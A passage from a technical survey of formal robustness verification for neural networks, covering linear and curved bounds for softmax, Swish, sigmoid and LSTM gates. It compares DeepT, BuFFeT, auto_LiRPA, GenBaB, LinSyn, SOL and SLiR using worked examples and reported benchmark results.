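DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues presented in 2021, changed the softmax bound in two ways. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, as DeepZ does, and starts from a different formula for the same function:

> a_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(s_2 − s_1) + … + e^(s_n − s_1))

Here the input appears only in the denominator, so the verifier doesn't need to bound a product at the end. DeepT also enforces the constraint that the weights add up to 1, while Shi and colleagues did not use it. Suppose two keys have weights between 0.269 and 0.731, and both value vectors have 10 in the same coordinate. The weighted sum in that coordinate is exactly 10 because the weights add up to 1. Without the constraint, the verifier would have to allow both weights to be at their minimum or maximum together, so its bounds on the sum would be 5.4 and 14.6.

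Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, allow curved bounds as long as the lower bound is convex and the upper bound is concave, which suits a convex optimisation solver. The exponential is convex, so it can serve as its own lower bound, avoiding the loss from replacing it with a tangent. The same is true of the reciprocal. The upper bounds on both functions are still chords.

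They get still tighter bounds by taking the logarithm first. The logarithm of a softmax weight is

> log a_1 = −log(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1) + … + e^(s_n − s_1))

This function is concave, so it is its own concave upper bound. Applying the chord of the exponential then gives a concave upper bound on a_1. The lower bound needs an extra approximation. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is at least as tight as their exponential-reciprocal one for any number of keys, but they can prove the same for the lower bound only with two keys. With more keys, the logarithmic lower bound is sometimes looser, though this was uncommon in their numerical tests. In some of those tests, the logarithmic lower bound reduced the average gap to less than a third of its size, and the logarithmic upper bound consistently halved it.

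With two keys the differences are easy to compute. The table again uses scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and gives the value of each bound on a weight when both scores are 0. The true weight is 0.5, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Bound | Lower | Upper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, product of exponential and reciprocal | 0.329 | 0.976 | 0.647 |
| Plain interval | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
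| Linear, from score differences | 0.353 | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| Curved, exponential and reciprocal | 0.393 | 0.607 | 0.214 |
| Curved, with logarithm | 0.443 | 0.556 | 0.112 |
| CROWN's sigmoid lines | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.009 |

The bounds in the last row are possible because softmax with two keys is the sigmoid of s_1 − s_2, which lies between −1 and 1 here. Two straight lines fitted to the whole function leave a gap about 12 times smaller than the gap left by the best curved bounds assembled from parts. With three or more keys, softmax depends on several score differences, so the sigmoid lines no longer apply.

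Back-substitution can't use curved bounds directly, but it can use their tangent planes, which are sound linear bounds. According to Ataei, version 0.8.0 of auto_LiRPA treats softmax as one operation and bounds it with the results of Wei and colleagues.

### Choosing between the planes

The products inside attention still used plane A. In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, introduced BuFFeT, which uses both planes. At every point, the higher of A and B is a sound lower bound, and ReLU can express it:

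> max(A, B) = A + ReLU(B − A)

This bound has a fold in it, so it isn't linear, and keeping it at every product would lead to exponentially many cases. Replacing the ReLU by its usual lower line, with a slope α between 0 and 1, gives

> (1 − α)·A + α·B

With α = 0, this is the plane of Shi and colleagues. Every other α also gives a sound plane, so the verifier can adjust α by gradient descent to raise the bound on the margin, as α-CROWN does with ReLU slopes. In the example with two margins, it would move α to 0 for one margin and to 1 for the other, proving both positive. The upper planes work the same way.

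Liu and colleagues test this optimised version, o-BuFFeT, and a faster one, r-BuFFeT, which picks 0 or 1 using DeepPoly's rule for ReLU. But B − A always ranges from −w to w over the rectangle, where w is the product of the two widths, and on a symmetric range both choices leave the same area. The experiments still found differences between r-BuFFeT and the older planes, so the program probably computes this range more tightly than the printed formula, or breaks ties by some convention.

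The verifier ran 140 tasks on each of ten models. In each task, it searched for the largest ℓ1 change to one word that it could certify. Eight of the models had one, two, three or six layers, a width of 512 and no division in the normalisation. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model.

With one layer, all the methods performed about equally, but the advantage of r-BuFFeT and o-BuFFeT grew with depth. On six-layer models, the certified distance was up to 1.8 times the older method's with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. o-BuFFeT did worse than the older method on only one of the 1,400 tasks.

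The optimised version, o-BuFFeT, is much slower. On six-layer SST models, the search took an average of 11 seconds with the older planes, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT. In one run that Liu and colleagues plot, o-BuFFeT started from random values of α and needed about 600 steps to match the older planes. Starting from α = 0, which they suggest as future work, would match them from the outset and might avoid some of that time. If the program also kept the best bound it found, it could never do worse than the older planes.

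### Certifying an attention head as a whole

Every method so far bounds one operation at a time. Ataei shows that this makes the bounds looser in a way that better slopes can't fix. When a function is a sum of curved terms, bounding each term separately adds up their individual maxima, even if no single input reaches all of them. The variance in layer normalisation is an extreme case.

Ataei therefore bounds a whole attention head in one optimisation problem. The method lists all perturbations and attention weights and introduces a new variable for the product of any two entries. Scores and outputs are linear in these variables. To tie the new variables to the actual products, the method constrains their matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. For softmax, it bounds the exponential below by the curve itself and above by a chord, and constrains the weights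 to sum to 1.

If the query is fixed, each attention score depends on only one perturbed vector, and an algorithm can compute the exact worst case efficiently, in a median of 0.13 seconds on GPT-2 small. If a query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two words. Both cases use the same softmax, so the hardness comes from the product of query and key.

The tests covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on five prompts of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The perturbations apply to the normalised vectors that each head takes as input, so the tests do not cover layer normalisation. The table shows the gap between the certified bound and the worst output that a search found, as a share of the output's full range.

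| Largest change, relative to a vector's length | Median gap | Heads within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 24% |

The last column counts each head separately for every prompt and position tested. For small perturbations, halving the permitted change cuts the absolute gap to about a quarter of its size, as the theory predicts. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Both of those methods ran in auto_LiRPA with the curved softmax bounds, so the three-step decomposition of softmax can't explain why their bounds were looser.

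Bounds this precise are slow to compute. With a varying query, a single head took a median of 22 seconds when it attended to five tokens and 382 seconds when it attended to 13. At 382 seconds per head, certifying all 144 heads at one position of one prompt would take about 15 hours on the same machine. This would produce 144 separate bounds on head outputs, but not a proof about the model's prediction.

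### How large the verified transformers are

In 2020, Shi and colleagues verified transformers with up to three layers and about 1.6 million weights, not counting the word vectors, and considered BERT too difficult to verify tightly. The text models of Shao and colleagues were even smaller. By the same count, the six-layer models of Liu and colleagues have about 9.4 million weights, and TinyBERT's four layers have about 4.5 million. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 12 layers of width 768, but its certificates apply only to single heads.

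The permitted changes are small too. Liu and colleagues perturb one word per sentence. Shi and colleagues also tried perturbing two, in sentences of up to 16 words. For three-layer models, this roughly halved the average certified distance. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a certified region around a word's vector may contain few other meaningful words, so a proof doesn't necessarily cover replacing the word with a synonym. They point to methods that instead fit the region around a chosen set of replacement words. A verifier like BuFFeT could then use that as its input region.

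## Assembling bounds for a new function from simpler ones

A new activation function usually combines familiar operations. Swish, for example, is x times sigmoid(x), and verifiers already have linear bounds for sigmoid and for products. Decomposition bounds each part with its existing rule and combines the results, so nobody has to analyse the new function as a whole. The three-step bound for softmax works this way, but experts chose its steps by hand. auto_LiRPA automates the decomposition for any formula whose operations it supports.

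### From single operations to a whole network

auto_LiRPA reads a network as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as an addition or a sigmoid, and the edges show which results it uses. Deep-learning software already uses such graphs to compute gradients, and Xu and colleagues compare their algorithm to automatic differentiation, which freed researchers from deriving gradients by hand for every new design.

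Each type of operation has a bounding rule, and Xu and colleagues took most of these rules from earlier papers. Rules for weighted sums, functions of one variable and functions of two variables are enough for most networks. For instance, each entry in the product of two uncertain matrices is a sum of two-variable products.

Back-substitution works through the graph from the output to the inputs and processes a node only after every node that uses it. So if x appears twice in a formula, the algorithm adds its two coefficients before it bounds x.

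Soundness follows by induction. The initial bound on the output is the output itself, which is valid. Each step replaces a term in the lower bound with something that is never larger, so the lower bound stays valid, and upper bounds work the same way. A new architecture or activation function therefore needs no new proof, provided that the rule for every operation in it is sound.

The same code also handles problems the original rules were not written for. Network weights are nodes too, so Xu and colleagues could bound how much a network's loss changes when its weights move slightly. They also certified sentence classifiers against replacing up to six words with synonyms. Allowing synonym replacements changes only the last step, in which the verifier minimises a linear function over the permitted inputs.

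General bounds can still be too loose to prove anything. For a normally trained transformer with 82% accuracy, Xu and colleagues certified 65% of test sentences against one replaced word and 39% against six. The same method certified no test sentences for a normally trained LSTM with 85% accuracy.

The list of rules also has gaps. When Paulsen and Wang tested auto_LiRPA, it had no rule for the maximum of two quantities, so they couldn't run it on an LSTM with hard tanh, which limits x to the range from −1 to 1. Rewriting the formula can sometimes help. For example, hard tanh equals ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, which uses only operations that auto_LiRPA supports.

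### Swish in two steps

Paulsen and Wang illustrate decomposition with Swish on the range from −1.5 to 5.5. The first step bounds z = sigmoid(x). Its lower line is the chord, and its upper line passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve at about 0.71:

> 0.116x + 0.357 ≤ z ≤ 0.221x + 0.514

The second step bounds the product x·z. Here x lies between −1.5 and 5.5 and z between 0.182 and 0.996, the values of sigmoid at the two endpoints. The planes for a product, already familiar from attention, give

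> 0.182x − 1.5z + 0.274 ≤ x·z ≤ 0.996x − 1.5z + 1.494

Since z has a negative coefficient, the lower bound takes the upper line for z, and the upper bound takes the lower line. Collecting the terms gives

> −0.149x − 0.497 ≤ swish(x) ≤ 0.822x + 0.959

Paulsen and Wang print the lines −0.15x − 0.495 and 0.825x + 0.96, which come from the same calculation with values rounded to two decimals. Because of the rounding, both lines are slightly on the wrong side of Swish at x = −1.5.

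Without rounding, the upper line is exactly the chord of Swish. The chord is sound on this range, so no other sound upper line leaves less area. Paulsen and Wang describe LinSyn's upper line as slightly better, but the difference probably comes from rounding or from the implementation.

The lower line is very loose. It slopes downward, although Swish rises from −0.27 to 5.48 over the range. The best lower line, 1.063x − 0.370, touches Swish at about x = 1.66 and meets it again at the right endpoint. The gaps below are measured at the midpoint, x = 2, so they equal the average gaps over the range.

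| Bounds for Swish | Lower at x = 2 | Upper at x = 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval | −1.49 | 5.48 | 6.97 |
| Decomposition | −0.79 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
| Best lines for Swish as a whole | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.85 |

Decomposition halves the gap of the plain interval, but its gap is still four times the smallest possible one.

The result also depends on how the verifier finds the range of z. Sigmoid's upper line reaches 1.73 at x = 5.5, although sigmoid stays below 1. A verifier that used this line to find the range of z, instead of evaluating sigmoid at the endpoints, would get a gap of 5.96.

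### Why the product step loses so much

Paulsen and Wang explain that bounding sigmoid with lines partly loses the information that both factors of Swish, x and z = sigmoid(x), depend on x. A lower plane for x·z has to be sound at all corners of the rectangle for x and z, including x = −1.5, z = 0.996, where the product is −1.49, and x = 5.5, z = 0.182, where it is 1.00. Neither pair can occur in Swish, because sigmoid is smallest at the left end of the range and largest at the right.

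The centre of the rectangle is halfway between these two corners, so no sound lower plane can be higher than −0.245 there. Tilting the plane differently could raise the decomposed line for Swish to this height at x = 2, but no choice of plane or sigmoid lines could raise it further. The gap would still be 2.85, so slope optimisation can't recover most of the loss.

The upper planes depend on the other two corners, where x and z are both at their minimum or both at their maximum. These pairs do occur in Swish, so the upper line lost no tightness.

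Little of the loss comes from the error in sigmoid's lines. If the verifier could insert the exact value of sigmoid at x = 2 into the lower plane, the bound there would rise only from −0.79 to −0.68, still far below the 1.76 that the best line gives. Most of the loss comes from the product plane, which must also hold for pairs of values that can't occur together.

### When the factors are separate variables

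If this explanation is right, decomposition should lose little on an LSTM gate. In σ(x)·tanh(y), x and y are separate sums, and a plane designed for the whole product must also be sound for every pair of values in their rectangle. The product step therefore covers no additional pairs, and the only extra loss comes from the lines that bound sigmoid and tanh.

The LSTM example is consistent with this. On its rectangle, with x between −2 and 2 and y between −1 and 1, the best planes for the whole function leave an average gap of 0.58. Bounding sigmoid and tanh with CROWN's lines and then their product with planes leaves 0.63, only 9% more. Paulsen and Wang found no advantage over auto_LiRPA on a standard LSTM and give the same reason.

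Larger experiments gave similar results. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, verified the seven-frame MNIST classifier that had been the hardest for Prover. Prover, which uses planes for whole LSTM products, certified 63 of 100 images, while α,β-CROWN, which bounds sigmoid, tanh and multiplication separately, certified 82 without splitting any ranges. For each product, α,β-CROWN optimised weighted averages of the two planes, the same family that BuFFeT later used for attention. The verifiers also optimise differently, so the planes alone may not explain the difference, but decomposition clearly did not put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage here.

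Bounding factors separately doesn't help if one of them is itself hard to decompose. Paulsen and Wang also tested LSTMs that used the log-log function, 1 − e^(−e^x), in place of sigmoid, and LinSyn did much better than auto_LiRPA on these. The function has one exponential inside another. For x between −2 and 2, the inner exponential runs from 0.14 to 7.39, and the outer one has to be bounded over that whole range. Even with the best lines at each step, the average gap is 0.75, compared with 0.14 for the best lines for the function as a whole. The gap can therefore be more than five times as wide as necessary before the verifier bounds the product.

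### Splitting the ranges

Because product planes fit much better on narrow ranges, decomposition gains a lot from splitting. Splitting the Swish range at its midpoint, 2, and bounding each half separately gives these average gaps:

| | Decomposition | Best lines for Swish as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| One range | 3.40 | 0.85 |
| Two halves | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Splitting the range once makes decomposition slightly tighter on average than the best single pair of lines for the whole range. But the verifier then has to prove the property for both halves, and the left half is harder because its gap is 1.29, compared with 0.28 on the right.

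GenBaB, a framework by Shi and colleagues, automates such splits for any operation with a bounding rule. Like other branch-and-bound verifiers, it splits only if a first attempt fails, then keeps splitting the cases it can't prove.

GenBaB splits the input of an operation instead of the operation itself. When one quantity feeds several operations, as the cell state of an LSTM does, a single split tightens the bounds on all of them. In Swish, splitting x narrows the ranges of both factors.

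With ReLU, the obvious place to split is zero. For curved functions, GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the lower and upper lines on the two sides. In the Swish example, moving the split from 2 to 1.4 reduces the average gap from 0.78 to 0.68. GenBaB computes these points in advance for a grid of ranges between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. This takes one or two minutes for a network with a single activation function and about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a transformer. The table takes up 4 megabytes for functions of one variable and 800 megabytes for products.

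GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split, and computing the exact effect of every possible split would take too long. It therefore recomputes only the operations directly after a candidate neuron, then inserts the linear bounds it saved for that neuron during the first attempt, which are in terms of the network's input. An older heuristic for ReLU networks discards these linear terms, which makes its estimates less accurate.

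### What splitting gained

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They kept only images on which both CROWN's proof and an attack had failed, so the counts below cover hard cases and are not overall certification rates. Vision transformers apply attention to patches of an image.

| Network | Images tested | Verified without splitting | Verified with GenBaB |
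|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 units | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 64 units | 100 | 9 | 14 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

Most of the gain on transformers comes from splitting their ReLUs rather than their products and divisions. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 47 and 55 images, and splitting the other operations as well added two and one, respectively. The LSTMs, which have no ReLU, gained only four and five images.

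The choice of which neuron to split mattered most for the sine network. Branch and bound verified 9 images with the older heuristic and midpoint splits, 56 with the new heuristic, and 60 with the new heuristic and precomputed split points. On the larger GELU network, neither change improved on the basic version's 39 verified images.

Each image had a time limit of 300 seconds on one graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti. If the first bounds are very loose, this isn't enough time for splitting to help. On an MNIST network with nine sigmoid layers, GenBaB verified 62 of 100 images with or without splitting, while attacks showed that at most 92 could be verified. Shi and colleagues suggest that the bounds may be loose because the network wasn't trained for robustness.

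Decomposition also let GenBaB verify a property that itself contains nonlinear operations. In a benchmark from power-grid planning, a network outputs settings for power plants, and the verifier must check them against physical constraints that contain sines, products and squares. These constraints become part of the same graph as the network. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 instances. GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting and 21 when it split only ReLUs.

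Shi and colleagues bounded GELU as a whole, so the GELU results in the table don't measure how well splitting repairs a decomposed activation function. They derived its lines by hand, using the chord above and a tangent below when the range crosses zero. They also bounded sine as a whole and by hand. A range of sine can contain several peaks and troughs, and the verifier has to find the limiting tangents in the correct cycles.

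Hand-made rules like this take a lot of code as well as analysis. Kern and colleagues counted 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN for bounding the one-variable functions that their own method also supports. Decomposition can avoid the need for more such rules, but they warn that it can produce looser bounds and require more computation.

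## Computing bounds from a function's definition during verification

Decomposition is loosest when the parts of a formula depend on the same input, as both factors of Swish do. LinSyn (2022), SOL (2023) and SLiR (June 2026) avoid this problem by bounding the function as a whole. Each takes a function and an input range and returns sound linear bounds, without needing a case analysis of the function's curvature. All three run inside auto_LiRPA, which calls them during verification and does the back-substitution itself.

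### LinSyn: a candidate line and a proof

For LSTM products, Prover fitted a plane to sample points and then moved it by its exact violation, which its designers found by solving equations by hand. Paulsen and Wang kept the two stages in LinSyn but replaced the hand-solved equations with a numerical search and an SMT solver. To get an upper line, LinSyn goes through five steps:

1. It evaluates the function at evenly spaced points in the range.
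2. A linear program finds the line with the least area under it among all lines that are on or above the function at those points.
3. A local search finds the point where the function rises furthest above this line. The search algorithm, L-BFGS-B, starts from the worst of a set of sample points and follows the derivative.
4. LinSyn raises the line by the violation it found, plus a safety margin of about one millionth.
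5. The solver dReal tries to prove that the raised line is sound. If it fails, LinSyn raises the line by another millionth and tries again.

Lower lines work the same way, and for a function of two variables the line becomes a plane.

### The sigmoid example, recalculated

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the first two steps with sigmoid on the range from −1 to 3.5, but their printed numbers don't fit together, either in the preprint or in the conference version. Their sample points are −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. With the corrected factor of 5.625, the linear program for a line c₁x + c₂ is

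> minimise 5.625·c₁ + 4.5·c₂
>
> subject to −c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.269, 0.25c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.562, 1.5c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.818, 2.75c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.940

The objective is 4.5 times the line's height at the midpoint, x = 1.25. The solver can therefore lower the line there until it touches the samples on either side, at x = 0.25 and x = 1.5. The line through these two points is 0.204x + 0.511, which is above the other two samples.

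The printed solution is 0.104x + 0.649. At x = 1.5 this line is at 0.805, below sigmoid's 0.818, so it violates one of the constraints. The misprinted factor of 6.625 can't explain the error. It would move the point where the objective evaluates the line from x = 1.25 to x = 1.47, but both points lie between the same two samples, so the solution would be the same.

The correct candidate is unsound between 0.25 and 1.5, where sigmoid curves above it. The violation is largest at x = 0.914, where the slopes are equal. Sigmoid is 0.714 there and the line is 0.698, so LinSyn has to raise the line by 0.016, to about 0.204x + 0.527. The raised line has height 0.782 at the midpoint, compared with 0.777 for the best possible upper line.

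Halving the spacing between samples reduces the shift from 0.016 to 0.005 and brings the final line within 0.0002 of the best height. Shifting the printed line by 0.024 would also make it sound. An error in the linear program therefore makes the bound looser but doesn't affect soundness, which depends only on the last step.

### What dReal proves

The local search can miss the worst point, so LinSyn needs a proof that doesn't rely on it. dReal looks for a point where the raised line is less than a small number δ above the function. It splits the range into pieces and uses interval arithmetic to find a lower limit for the gap on each piece. If the limit is above δ, the piece contains no such point. Otherwise dReal cuts the piece in two and repeats the test. (Paulsen and Wang describe the test the other way round, with an upper limit below δ.)

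In the sigmoid example, a single test can show that the raised line stays above the curve from x = 2.25 to x = 3.5, because the line is at least 0.986 there and sigmoid is at most 0.971. Near x = 0.914, the line almost touches the curve, so the pieces there have to be far smaller.

If dReal rules out a violation in every piece, the line is sound. If it reaches a piece too small to cut further, it reports a violation that may not be real. The safety margin in step 4 keeps these false reports rare. Paulsen and Wang set δ to 10⁻⁷ and note that a larger value would make the proof faster but the line slightly looser.

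The first three steps need only the function's values, so they work for any function a program can evaluate. dReal also needs an interval rule for every operation in the formula. Paulsen and Wang found no activation function that used an unsupported operation, and a user could add a missing rule.

Functions with many peaks could require many retries. If the local search underestimated the largest violation by 0.01, LinSyn would need about 10,000 more calls to dReal, because each retry raises the line by only a millionth. Paulsen and Wang expect this to be uncommon because activation functions typically have few local minima.

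### LinSyn against auto_LiRPA and POPQORN

Paulsen and Wang tested LinSyn on nine networks. Six are convolutional image classifiers. Those for MNIST have 2,608 neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Those for CIFAR-10 have 5,376 neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 1/255. The other three networks are LSTMs with 64 hidden units that classify film reviews, and only the first word's vector could change, by up to 0.04 per coordinate. Paulsen and Wang took 100 test inputs per network and left out those it misclassified. They ran auto_LiRPA with its default decomposition.

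| Network | auto_LiRPA: certified | auto_LiRPA: time | LinSyn: certified | LinSyn: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 15 s | 76% | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 359 s | 72% | 814 s |
| MNIST, log-log | 0% | 38 s | 24% | 867 s |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 69 s | 35% | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 1,217 s | 31% | 1,163 s |
| CIFAR-10, log-log | 59% | 98 s | 69% | 717 s |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 37 s | 91% | 1,074 s |
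| LSTM, hard tanh | not supported | – | 64% | 2,300 s |
| LSTM, log-log | 16% | 1,072 s | 82% | 2,859 s |

The gains were largest for GELU, whose formula puts a cubic polynomial inside tanh and then multiplies the result by x. LinSyn often made the final output ranges two to five times narrower.

The exception is the standard LSTM, whose products combine separate variables. LinSyn certified slightly less there and took 29 times as long. Its speed was comparable for GELU on CIFAR-10, but it took 53 times as long for Swish on MNIST. Paulsen and Wang nevertheless call the overall speed comparable.

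They also ran POPQORN, which uses planes designed specifically for the standard LSTM, on that architecture. It certified 93% in 1,517 seconds. LinSyn, a general program, came close at 90% and took only 1,074 seconds. The same LinSyn run appears as 91% in their comparison with auto_LiRPA. In the introduction, they claim accuracy "equal to or better than" POPQORN's, which these figures don't support.

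Paulsen and Wang published their code with scripts to reproduce both comparisons. When Kern and colleagues reran LinSyn on the six image networks in 2026, their counts agreed closely with the published shares. In their counts, the 69% for the CIFAR-10 log-log network corresponds to 27 images, because the network classified only about 39 of the 100 correctly.

### SOL: lines with a known distance from the best

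LinSyn doesn't report how far its line is from the best possible one. *SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) presents a tool that finds a line within any tolerance of the best one that the user sets. It solves the same kind of linear program on sample points, but uses a Lipschitz constant instead of an SMT solver. This constant is a number L such that the function's values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. For sigmoid, L is 1/4, its steepest slope.

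SOL divides the range into cells and samples the centre of each. In one variable, the slope of the fitted line is at most L, like that of the function, so the gap between them changes by at most 2L per unit of distance. If a cell extends a distance δ on either side of its centre, a gap of 2Lδ at the centre is enough to prove the line sound on the whole cell.

This test is wasteful where the line nearly touches the function, since both have almost the same slope there and the gap changes slowly. SOL therefore has a second test. With a for the line's slope, f′ for the function's slope at the centre, and L₂ for a limit on how fast the function's slope changes, a sufficient gap is

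> |f′ − a|·δ + ½·L₂·δ²

SOL uses the smaller of the two requirements. For sigmoid, L₂ is 0.096. On the same range from −1 to 3.5, divided into four equal cells, the linear program returns 0.173x + 0.547, which passes through sigmoid at the centres of the two middle cells.

| Centre of the cell | Gap at the centre | Required by the first test | Required by the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4375 | 0.079 | 0.281 | 0.052 |
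| 0.6875 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.043 |
| 1.8125 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.044 |
| 2.9375 | 0.104 | 0.281 | 0.085 |

The second test already proves that the line is sound on the two outer cells. If we raise the line by 0.045, it is sound on the middle cells too.

The optimality guarantee comes from comparing the line's height at the midpoint before and after this shift. The unshifted line only has to be above four samples, so it is at most as high there as the best sound line. The shifted line is sound, so it is at least as high as the best one. Here the height is 0.763 before the shift and 0.807 after it, and the best height is 0.777. If the difference between the first two exceeds the tolerance, SOL splits only the cells that needed the shift and solves the linear program again. Splitting the two middle cells reduces the necessary shift from 0.045 to 0.011.

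Each round of splitting in this example adds two cells and divides the shift by about four, so high precision needs few cells. With the first test and equal cells, a shift below 0.00001 would take more than 100,000 cells. In certification runs, SOL typically ends with about 500 samples. Its measured running time grew roughly with the square of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess area.

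SOL is much slower in the worst case. This happens with a linear function, for example, because the bounding line touches it everywhere and SOL has to split every cell. For a function of d variables, the proven limit on the running time is proportional to ε^(−2d).

Biktairov and Deshmukh also wrote a faster solver for the linear program in one variable. It starts with a trial height for the line at the midpoint. Each sample to the left sets a maximum for the slope, and each sample to the right sets a minimum. If some slope satisfies all of these limits, the height is sufficient and the solver tries a lower one. The solver took far less time than Gurobi and SciPy, two general-purpose solvers.

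On 3,000 random ranges for GELU, log-log and Swish, SOL with ε = 10⁻⁵ came ten times closer to the best possible area than LinSyn and took a third of the time. The extra precision hardly helped certification. On the six image networks from LinSyn's tests, SOL's certified share was at most two percentage points higher than LinSyn's, and on three of them it was the same. Reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ narrowed the output ranges by less than 1%.

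SOL's gain was in speed. With ε = 10⁻³, it took 87 to 150 seconds per network, compared with 360 to 580 for LinSyn. On the two GELU networks, SOL was also faster than auto_LiRPA's decomposition, which took 230 and 700 seconds and certified almost nothing.

LinSyn's lines were therefore already so close to the least area that getting closer couldn't certify many more images. As the example with two sigmoid neurons showed, the least-area lines don't always give the best output bound. SOL and LinSyn return one line per side, and choosing another slope means rerunning the whole procedure.

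### SLiR: fix the slope, then compute the offset

Kern and colleagues reverse the order in SLiR. They fix a slope m first and compute the lowest offset that makes the line sound:

> b(m) = the maximum of f(x) − m·x over [l, u]

Soundness follows from the definition of the offset. Since b(m) is at least f(x) − mx at every point of the range, the line mx + b(m) is at least f(x) there. For a lower line, the offset is the minimum of f(x) − mx over the range. Every slope gives a sound line, so gradient descent can change the slopes without making the bounds unsound.

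The maximum is either at an endpoint or at a point where the slope of f equals m. For sigmoid, with s for σ(x), these points solve the quadratic equation s(1 − s) = m that DeepCert uses for its parallel tangent, so

> s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), and x = −ln(1/s − 1)

With the slope 0.2043 from the LinSyn example, the two solutions are x = ±0.914, so there are four candidates:

| x | σ(x) | σ(x) − 0.2043x |
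|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.473 |
| −0.914 | 0.286 | 0.473 |
| 0.914 | 0.714 | 0.527 |
| 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.256 |

The largest value gives the upper line 0.204x + 0.527, which matches LinSyn's shifted line except for the safety margin. The smallest value gives a lower line with the same slope and an offset of 0.256. Four evaluations replace the sampling, the linear program, the local search and the solver.

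The same method works for any function f where f′(x) = m can be solved with a formula. These include tanh, the exponential, the square root and ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 otherwise. For sine, the range can contain many solutions, but the peaks of sin(x) − mx rise or fall steadily from one cycle to the next unless m is zero, so only the first or last peak matters. For a function made of straight pieces, the candidates are its corners and the endpoints, so the method also covers HardSigmoid, which DeepPoly's rule does not.

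### Functions without a formula for the critical points

There is no such formula for Swish, GELU and similar functions. Searching numerically for b(m) at every neuron and gradient step, with a proof each time, would take too long. SLiR therefore replaces the function with two piecewise linear functions that enclose it, and does this once, before the optimisation starts.

SLiR first approximates the function by a chain of chords, making each as long as it can while keeping the error near 0.0001. Near zero, where Swish curves most, a chord can be about 0.04 long. This step uses ordinary numerical routines without proven guarantees. SLiR then raises each chord by a proven upper limit on how far the function rises above it, and lowers a copy by a proven upper limit on how far the function falls below it. Neighbouring chords can move by different amounts, so the enclosing functions may jump where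 two pieces meet, but the bounds remain sound.

To find the offset for a slope m, SLiR maximises the upper enclosing function minus mx. This difference is a straight line on each piece, so its maximum on that piece is at one of the two ends. A single pair of enclosing functions covers the ranges of all neurons in a layer, while LinSyn calls dReal separately for every neuron.

The proven limits on the chords come from the Piyavskii method, which also relies on a Lipschitz constant, L. Between two sampled points, the function can rise from either one at a rate of at most L. Lines rising from the two points at this rate meet at a peak, and the function between the points can't go above it. The method samples the function under the highest peak, which replaces that peak with two lower ones, and repeats this until the highest peak is within 0.0001 of the function.

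Kern and colleagues made two changes to the standard method. First, users can give different Lipschitz constants for different parts of the axis, which lowers the peaks where the function is flat. Second, they narrowed the range of slopes allowed for the difference between the function and a chord. Swish, for example, has slopes between −0.1 and 1.1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.1. That constant allows slopes from −1.1 to 1.1. For a chord of slope 1, the standard method allows Swish minus the chord to have any slope from −2.1 to 2.1. Subtracting the chord's slope from the range −1.1 to 1.1 gives −2.1 to 0.1.

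### Which slopes are worth trying

Every slope gives a sound bound, but many are useless because another slope gives a tighter one. On the interval from −1 to 3.5, an upper line for sigmoid with slope 0.3 touches the curve at the left endpoint. The line CROWN uses, with slope 0.236, touches the curve at the same point and is lower everywhere else on the interval. Kern and colleagues prove that an upper line can always be improved in this way if its slope is outside the range of slopes of the function's concave envelope. Here, the useful upper slopes run from 0.028 to 0.236.

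For the lower line, the corresponding envelope is the chord, so 0.156 is the only useful slope and there is nothing to optimise. Kern and colleagues suggest that having a narrower range of slopes to choose from might explain why optimisation helped less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

SLiR estimates the useful range from sample points. An error in the estimate can only affect tightness, because the offset still guarantees soundness. To keep gradient descent within the range, SLiR writes the slope as

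> slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ)

and optimises θ, which can take any value. The slope can come as close as it likes to either end without quite reaching it. This matters because the best slope can be at an end. In the example with two sigmoid neurons, the useful slopes run from 0.105 to 0.204. The best bound on the margin needs the smallest one for the lower line and the largest for the upper line.

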